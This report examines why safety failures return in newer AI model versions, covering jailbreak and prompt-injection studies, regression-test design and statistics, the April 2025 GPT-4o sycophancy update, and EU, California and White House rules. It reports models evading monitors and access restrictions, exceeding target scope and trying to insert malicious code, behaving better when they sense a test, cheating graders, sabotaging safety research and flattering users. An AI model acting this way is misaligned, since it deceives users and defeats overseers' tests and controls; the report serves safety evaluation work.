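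None of these three dips appears at k = 1, which measures a single attempt. Suppose, for example, that an old model writes a secure program 40% of the time on each of two tasks, while a new model manages 0% on one and 80% on the other. The average for a single attempt is still 40%. But with 50 attempts per task, the old model would almost certainly produce a secure program for both tasks, and the new model for only one. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that the middle versions had similarly lost all ability to write secure code for some tasks.

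Some weaknesses also came back. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing programs with eval injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as code, but it returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the study's 16 most common weaknesses.

One of the regressions seems to have occurred because newer models wrote more sophisticated code, not because they lost the ability to avoid a known mistake. In a task that involved searching text, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for the exact words the user supplied. The newest models wrote code that treated those words as a regular expression, a compact way of describing patterns in text. This makes the search more flexible, but it also lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes an enormous amount of time to process.

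Despite these reversals, the newest version in all seven families produced working, secure code more often than the first.

### Evidence that newer models are safer

Jailbreak research also supports a long-term improvement in safety. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. It counted an attack as successful only if the reply fully answered the original question, so replies that began willingly but contained little of use did not count. The attack success rate generally fell as models got newer, most clearly within a single family. The automated judge agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 difficult cases, so poor judging is unlikely to explain the trend.

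The improvement may be larger than it looks. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes seemed safer because they could not follow the complicated instructions in an attack. If newer models follow such instructions better, they had to refuse more often to keep the same score.

However, the study mostly measures resistance to published attack methods, which developers could already have trained against. Huang and colleagues prepared the attacks with two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o mini, and then used them on all 12 targets. The attackers in Franco's and Mitra's studies wrote new prompts for each target, which is a harder test and may be one reason those studies found reversals.

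Many individual releases also show no overall decline. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor on the company's main tests of harmful content. Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 across its tests of harmful requests, child safety, user wellbeing and bias. *V³AST-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 was safer than Opus 4.6 as a coding agent.

The long trend and the dips are compatible because they cover different lengths of time. Huang and colleagues compared many generations of models, while Anthropic released Fable 5.1 within three months of Fable 5. Early models failed so often that years of progress can outweigh a loss of a few points in one release. But a customer who upgrades from one version to the next can still end up with a less safe model.

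### Where the dips tend to fall

The regressions in Claude and GPT models were mostly on subjects where harmful and legitimate answers overlap. For example, advice on safer injection can protect someone who already uses drugs, and an explanation of how a fraud works can help a company detect it. A developer cannot simply train the model to avoid these subjects, so even a small change in training may change which requests the model refuses. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tested it directly.

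Safety varied less between versions when the request was clearly unacceptable or the developer had added extra protection. In Anthropic's child safety test, Fable 5.1 gave no harmful help in response to 99.90% of single requests. In Franco's study, both Fable models had low attack success rates on cybersecurity, one of the areas where Anthropic uses blocking classifiers. The rate for harassment stayed below 6% in every Gemma generation.

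There are exceptions. Biological weapons are among the most heavily guarded subjects, yet Fable 5.1 did worse on them than Mythos 5 in long conversations without a system prompt. Anthropic found that the system prompt and its other production safeguards reduced the problem. The rise in successful cybercrime attacks on Gemma 3 was also too large for a few borderline questions to explain.

These safeguards make it harder to compare successive products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send queries flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. A user of the newest model may therefore get an answer from an older one. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack on cybersecurity than either Fable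 model. But it is also less capable, so its harmful answers may do less damage.

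## Can pre-release tests detect a returning failure?

Pre-release tests can detect a returning failure if the developer still runs a test that covers it, though they are much more likely to miss rare failures. Anthropic's pre-release tests found that Fable 5.1 gave weaker answers about drugs. Three weeks later, Anthropic found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5.5, which scored slightly below Opus 5 on harmful requests, mainly those about illegal substances.

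### What developers test

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed earlier jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched automatically for new ones. OpenAI found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks. Neither the old cybersecurity attacks nor their variations led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The automated search found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. One part of this work took about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only those used by the model under attack.

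OpenAI also keeps a fixed set of attacks that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the attacks in each category come from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Type of attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
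| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These scores combine both halves of the set, but they still imply a minimum refusal rate for the held-out half. Even if Astra refused every cybersecurity attack from the familiar attacker, it must have refused at least 83% of those from the held-out attacker. The training therefore seems to have worked on attacks it did not include, though the two attackers may have used similar methods.

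In another test, attackers talk to the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. They get n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the model would pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the model would pass 99% of tests with one attempt, 90% with ten and 37% with 100. Real attempts are not independent, but this scoring accounts for an attacker's ability to keep trying.

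Anthropic runs its main test, which covers 16 policy areas, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. When it changes a test, it often runs the new version on older models. For example, before releasing Fable 5.1, it removed two tasks from an automated hacking test, added seven and upgraded a grader, then tested Fable 5.1 and three earlier models. It did not change other tests, including a set of 112 harmful computer tasks that it had used on Opus 5.

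xAI also keeps some old tests. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reused the refusal test it had introduced with Grok 4, which covers requests for help with serious crimes.

Google's record is harder to follow. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card, states that the company may update cards with new evaluations as a model changes. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of these documents, shows an update to the Gemini 4 Argon card on 13 October 2026. Anyone comparing a model with its successor needs the earlier figures as well as the updated ones. The AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of AI agents at MIT, notes that Google gave no absolute numbers for its usage-policy tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a starting rate, a reader cannot tell whether a later rise is a small change in a common failure or the return of a rare one.

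### Attacks that beat the old model

Astra scores much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's fixed attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* cites the cybersecurity result, a rise from 59% to 91.5%, as evidence that Astra's refusals are more robust. But OpenAI also says it expected the older models to score low, because the attackers had designed these prompts to defeat earlier models.

Choosing attacks because they beat the old model exaggerates progress. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. On the attacks that beat the old model, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is safer overall. This effect is unlikely to explain all of Astra's improvement, since Astra also did better against the adaptive attackers, which were quite different from those in its training.

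The larger problem is that such a set can reveal few regressions, because it contains few cases the old model handled safely. Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, so at most 5.8% could be negative flips, where Sol was safe and Astra was not. The set will be more useful for testing Astra's successor, because Astra refuses nearly all of these attacks, so a regression could appear on almost any of them.

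Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injections has a similar bias. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Gray Swan collects successful attacks from public competitions, and the models that people attacked in those competitions tend to score worse on the benchmark than other models. Anthropic now leaves the competition models out of its comparison, which makes the comparison fairer but removes some of the older models that a later release might be compared with.

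### Retired and changed tests

A test is saturated when recent models score so close to perfect that it no longer separates them. OpenAI has dropped two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because they were saturated. The tests it introduced with GPT-5.6 are already close to saturation. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for Sol. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions.

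A saturated test is useful for detecting a returning failure because new failures stand out against a near-perfect score, though dropping it makes sense if its purpose is to rank models. If the old model passed every prompt and the new one failed six, chance would be an unlikely explanation. When results are equally likely to change in either direction, all six changes go the same way only about 3% of the time. If the developer has dropped the test, nobody will see those failures unless another test covers them.

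Replacing a test can also interrupt the record of how successive models perform. Anthropic used to test models on influence operations and platform manipulation, such as running networks of fake accounts. For Fable 5.1, it replaced this test with 16 scenarios that cover more kinds of manipulation, each producing ten conversations, and it now counts partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful. Scores from the new test cannot be compared with those from the old one. Retesting older models on the new scenarios allows comparisons only with those models. Running both tests on at least one model would help connect the two sets of results.

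Tests can change even when their names stay the same. OpenAI warns against directly comparing the scores in its latest tables with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and data change over time. The older model may also have changed, since OpenAI's comparison figures can come from a later version than the one it first released. If the older model improved after launch, its successor would have to match a higher score, but the comparison would no longer show what changed between the two launches.

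Test settings can also affect results. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had allowed the models to reason before answering. Anthropic's software interface had begun to turn reasoning on by default, and Gray Swan's tests had not turned it off. The current system card corrects this, but anyone comparing it with an older card could mistake a difference caused by the settings for a change in safety.

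### Languages and safeguards

Anthropic's seven test languages are all widely spoken. A good score in Hindi or Korean is little evidence of how a model will handle Zulu prompts, which got past GPT-4's refusals, or Hausa prompts, which got past GPT-5.1's. The overall rate can also hide a large rise in failures in one tested language or policy area.

Testing a model alone and testing the finished product can lead to different conclusions about whether a failure has returned. OpenAI ran its fixed attacks on Astra alone, but replayed the historical jailbreaks with the product's safeguards in place. The whole system still blocked those jailbreaks, but the safeguards could have compensated for the model's own refusals being weaker than before. Weaker refusals would matter if an attacker found a way around the safeguards.

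Test results for a product can differ from those for the model itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to plant instructions in coding tasks for Fable 5.1, and 9.26% of its attempts succeeded. But Anthropic's classifiers diverted many requests to the older Opus 4.8, which supplied 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

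The 9.26% rate is relevant to customers, who would also get answers from Opus 4.8, but it provides almost no evidence about Fable 5.1. Even Fable 5.1's perfect record on 369 requests is weak evidence, because the attempts could plausibly have a true success rate of up to about 0.8%, assuming they were independent. Anthropic published separate results for each model. Without them, readers could have taken the 9.26% rate as a sign of weakness in Fable 5.1, which was hardly involved in the test.

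### How many prompts a test needs

Anthropic's main test was large enough to detect the regression in Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt, the model's harmless response rate was 2.27 points below Fable 5's. The margins were 0.21 points for Fable 5 and 0.73 for Fable 5.1. If the errors in the two figures are independent, the margin for the difference is

√(0.21² + 0.73²) ≈ 0.76,

so the fall was probably between 1.5 and 3.0 points.

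Much rarer failures require much larger tests. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the test uses separate, independent prompts for the two models, the number needed for each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80% chance of detection. The first row of the table uses the failure rates of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

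| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 5.33% | about 1,200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 |

The better a mitigation works, the more prompts it takes to notice that it has started to fail. Even a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would mean 1,000 more harmful answers for every million harmful requests.

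OpenAI has run at least one test on this scale, a simulation of internal programming work that compared Astra and Sol on 54,218 matched tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). By the same formula, detecting a difference of this size would take about 30,000 tasks per model, so the simulation was large enough to detect it.

Many safety tests are far smaller. The margins of error on OpenAI's fixed attacks suggest that each category has about 400 prompts. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology attacks, and its successor would have to fail on about 7% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In Anthropic's new influence test, which has 160 conversations, an 80% pass rate would have to fall to about 66% for the same chance of detection. The fall would probably have to be even larger, because ten conversations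 from the same scenario are not independent.

Making more attempts per scenario does not avoid the need for a large test. Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts on each scenario. If the success rate per attempt rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of scenarios with at least one success rises from 9.5% to 18.1%. About 250 scenarios would be enough to detect this increase, but at 100 attempts each, that is still about 25,000 attempts per model.

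Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the new model fails on every prompt the old one failed, plus some that the old one passed. About 8,000 prompts would then be enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, instead of 23,500. The reduction is smaller if the new model also fixes some of the old failures.

Testing each subject separately raises the risk of false alarms. If nothing had changed and a developer compared 16 policy areas at the 5% threshold, at least one area would have about a one in three chance of appearing to get worse. Retesting any such area with new prompts would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 1%.

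### Models that recognise the test

Even a large test can miss a returning failure if the new model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 2% in the old model to 4% in the new one. If the old model never recognises the tests, but the new model recognises half of them and behaves perfectly in those, both models will fail 2% of the tests.

Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

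OpenAI tried to check whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's improvement in the simulation of programming work. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, though a model may also recognise a test without writing that down.

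Cheating can also make a result hard to interpret, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. If a model passed a safety test, the developer would need to check whether it behaved as intended or exploited the grader.

### What a sound regression suite would contain

A regression suite for safety should keep old tests, including saturated ones, and run them under fixed conditions. When a grader or setting has to change, the developer should also rerun the tests on the old model. Saving each model's answers would help, because a new grader could then score them even after the model was no longer available.

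The suite would also need new variants of old attacks, since a model can resist familiar versions but not new ones. In 40 coding scenarios, Gray Swan's original attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, while a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Both figures include some answers from the fallback model, and Anthropic considers the stronger attack much more permissive than real conditions. Even so, a test that used only the original attacker would have made Opus 5 look very secure.

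The UK AI Security Institute found a similar contrast with Astra, which never went beyond its target in OpenAI's own hacking test. The institute built new simulations in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond its target in 60 of 499 runs, including by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so these rates may not match its behaviour in real work, but OpenAI's result did not hold in a related situation.

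Test results should be available for each subject and language, including some low-resource languages. They should cover both the model alone and the product with its safeguards. If a product passes some requests to another model, the results should show which model answered.

The developer should count negative flips, the prompts that the older model passed and the newer one fails, separately from the overall score. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, for example, had the same refusal rate (85.71%) on Anthropic's 112 harmful computer tasks, but they may not have failed on the same tasks. The developer should also rerun any prompt whose result changed, in case the change was due to chance.

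Finally, the developer should repeat the suite after every update, not only when it releases a model with a new name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in late September, and its *Deployment safety* lists documents for an October update to both models and another Luna update dated 29 October. Changes to system prompts and classifiers can also matter. Shortly before Fable 5.1's launch, Anthropic added instructions to the claude.ai system prompt that discouraged the model from describing self-harm as effective. A later edit could remove that protection without changing the model's weights.

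### Cost, contamination and training to the test

Cost is the most obvious objection. OpenAI reported using 200,000 GPU-hours, far more than most organisations could afford, but much of that went into finding attacks, and rerunning known ones is much cheaper. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens of output from Fable 5.2, so 23,500 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $1,900, plus the prompts and the judge. That is a small expense for a developer, even if each of 16 policy areas needs its own set. Long agent tasks and expert review cost much more, so a developer might run the simple tests after every update and save the others for larger changes or suspicious results.

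*Contamination* occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. It becomes more likely the longer a test has existed, and the model may then pass because it has learned the prompts. This is a good reason to keep some prompts private and write new variants, but old tests are still useful because a failure is informative even when the model has probably seen the test. A model that does much better on old prompts than on new ones of similar difficulty may have learned the old ones without becoming generally safer.

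*Training to the test* is harder to avoid because developers use test results to decide what to fix. A model can learn to refuse the failed prompts while the wider problem remains. Even without training on a test, a developer who repeatedly chooses the version with the best score is fitting the model to that test. One answer is to hold back part of the test suite until the final release decision.

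OpenAI created two tests after Astra had finished training. In one, a monitor has just blocked an agent's action. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent meets an access restriction or warning, which Sol tried to get around 64% of the time and Astra 19%. Astra could not have trained on either test, so these improvements are better evidence than gains on a test that guided its training. But once OpenAI uses the results to train later models, it will need new tests for the same purpose.

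### Can outsiders check the comparisons?

Outsiders usually have to rely on a developer's account of whether a new model is safer. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal software or private evaluation methods, while others required a lot of computing power or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic gave more information than either about contamination and comparisons with other models. It also criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contaminated training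 data.

CAISS was most critical of how Anthropic presented safety regressions. The UK institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection and handling self-harm. Anthropic included these results in the card, but CAISS thought the reassuring summary played them down. CAISS found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic was more direct in September, stating in its summary for Fable 5.1 that the model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

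Outsiders can check some claims with their own tests, as Franco did by attacking Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These tests require access to both versions but not the developer's private prompts. When CAISS published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in response to a US export control directive. While an old model is unavailable, an outsider can measure how often its successor fails but needs saved results from the old model to tell whether the failure rate has risen.

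## What do developers and regulators do when a failure returns?

A developer that finds a returning failure before a release can delay the release, retrain the model, put a safeguard around it, release it and disclose the problem, or do nothing. After a release, it can also withdraw the update.

These responses differ mainly in how fast they work and whom they protect. A change to the system prompt can take effect within hours, but only in products where the developer writes that prompt. Retraining changes the model for everyone, but it takes longer, and the developer has to retest the model. For drug advice, Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt first and put off the retraining. It later released Fable 5.1 with a disclosed regression. The disclosure did not fix the regression, but it warned business customers that they might need their own safety instructions.

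Delays are harder to document because a developer that holds a model back has little reason to announce it. OpenAI has described one case where it considered a delay but decided against it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could be a safety problem, especially for users' mental health.

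OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training separately, combine them in one model and then evaluate that model. During reinforcement learning, the model's reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

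The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If the new signals have a combined weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer's advantage is

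0.2(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.2 − 0.5w.

With one new signal at a weight of 0.25, the candid answer still scores 0.075 points higher than the flattering one. With both signals, w is 0.5 and the flattering answer scores 0.05 points higher. Testing each change on its own would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to please people would likely do well on such a test, whether or not its answers were better.

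Some expert testers noticed that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary users whom the model might flatter.

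OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said that releasing it was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. Some people had therefore used the update for up to five days.

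OpenAI said its main reward signal had held sycophancy in check, which suggests that a mitigated failure had returned. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on refusals because OpenAI had no sycophancy test, and so no earlier rate to compare with the new one. Doubt about what OpenAI wanted does not explain the lack of a test. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its written specification for model behaviour has a whole section against sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

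After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

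The sycophancy tests should help catch this failure if it returns. The rule on testers' judgement could matter more, because it also covers failures that nobody has thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI's only warning came from uneasy testers, whom the company overruled.

### An old jailbreak that worked on a new model

DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows what can happen when a developer leaves a known weakness in place. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the model for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They used requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro blocked every request that they made directly. They then tried three attacks that require little skill:

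| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | about 15 minutes | User's message |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | User's message and system message |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the answer |

These are averages, and in each subject the success rates were between 98% and 100%. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers could be detailed and competent.

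Someone had shared the first jailbreak on social media for use on V3.2, V4-Pro's predecessor. Struppek and colleagues found that it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. They concluded that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to address the weakness, which leaves open whether DeepSeek tried to fix it. Nobody had shown that V3.2 resisted this jailbreak, so the failure was not a reopening and had probably been there all along. A regression test that replayed known jailbreaks would have found it, but V4-Pro would have scored perfectly on a test that used only direct requests.

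Some other developers' models were much harder to break. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. None of its jailbreak attempts worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100.

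### Why downloadable weights are harder to repair

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in about a day because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. DeepSeek publishes V4-Pro's weights, so anyone can run a copy. DeepSeek can release a repaired version, but it cannot change existing copies or make people switch, and someone who wants harmful answers has a good reason to keep the old version.

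A developer also cannot add a classifier or system prompt to a copy of its model on someone else's computer. A public jailbreak for that copy can keep working indefinitely. The copy's owner may not need a jailbreak, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove refusals.

DeepSeek could still address part of this problem through its own online service, where Struppek and colleagues ran all their attacks. The company could filter out the public jailbreak there or stop users from supplying the start of an answer. These measures would protect only the service, but they would make misuse harder for people who cannot run such a large model themselves.

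Downloadable weights help researchers detect regressions because they can keep the old version and test it beside the new one. This was impossible for Fable 5 while Anthropic had shut it down. The safest time to fix an open model is still before its release, or while the developer offers it only through an online service.

### What the EU Code requires after an update

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its safety chapter, whose working groups were chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. It requires developers to always assess four of these: weapons such as biological and nuclear arms, cyberattacks,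 loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. They must also look for others.

Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the EU's AI Office, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, such as further post-training that materially changes the model's behaviour. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

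If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code therefore turns several voluntary responses into commitments, but only for systemic risks.

These duties can apply to an update even if it is not a new model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which illustrates how a developer might follow the Code, quotes EU guidelines under which everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run belongs to the same model's lifecycle. METR's imaginary developer runs quick tests after every phase of post-training and a full assessment whenever the model's behaviour changes materially.

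The weak point is that the developer decides whether a change is material. OpenAI had expected its April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle". A developer with the same expectation today could conclude it did not need a new report. Sycophancy also does not clearly fall under any of the four required risks.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which it calls the safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. A new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

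- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, including in the safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

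If a model qualifies, the developer does not need to have independent outside evaluators test it before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

The clause assumes that a new version no more capable than an old one is also no more dangerous, unless the developer has reason to think otherwise. This is sensible for capabilities, since a model that knows less biology can give less help with a biological weapon. The assumption is less reliable for refusals, which can weaken while capability stays the same.

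Suppose a reference model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a cheaper new model with slightly lower benchmark scores refuses only 90%. The new model gives harmful answers ten times as often, yet it passes the benchmark condition. The condition on known differences would rule it out only if the developer had noticed the change or should have foreseen it. The developer's own tests might reveal the change, because the developer must still evaluate the model under the exemption. But the developer would not have to involve outside evaluators, who might catch what it missed.

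An inherited failure could also go unreported. If the old and new models share a weakness, the developer has no difference between them to report. Any model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having passed the Code's risk assessment, as long as the developer has enough information about it and no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A well-known jailbreak might be such a reason, but the developer decides whether it is.

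A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, called this a "pretty broad ranging clause". It probably matters least for new flagship models, which usually score higher than their predecessors and so don't meet the benchmark condition. Smaller models and routine updates are more likely to qualify.

### California's frontier AI law

California's SB 53 is a binding law. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

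Smaller developers need to include only basic facts in the report, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it applies the term, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Worse advice about drugs or self-harm would not normally count.

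Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents on the law's list involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer that found an old jailbreak working again in its own tests would not have to report it as an incident.

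### The White House deadlines

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed the dates in December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
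| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House statement describes controls that monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This description fits the escape of OpenAI's agents in July better than it fits weakened refusals.

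The US government can also vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, under an executive order reported by Newsday (2026). Developers choose whether to take part. Such a review could give a developer time to repair a returning failure, if the failure concerned national security and the reviewers tested for it.

### Do any of these rules require developers to retest old failures?

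None of them explicitly requires a developer to rerun the tests that an earlier model failed. The EU Code comes closest. It requires developers to test whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how far anyone has already circumvented those safeguards and how likely they are to become less effective. It would be hard to test this properly without trying known jailbreaks on the new version. The Code also requires developers to give their evaluation teams past results where appropriate. But the developer chooses the tests, and the Code does not require it to keep old ones or to count the prompts on which only the new model fails.

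California requires large developers to summarise the assessments their own frameworks call for, and to comply with the frameworks they publish. A developer whose framework includes regression tests for catastrophic risks must therefore run them, but the law does not require a framework to include such tests.

The five White House commitments do not mention retesting either. The minimum standards due in January could include it, and the auditors could ask for it.

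## Why do some fixes survive a change of model and others fail?

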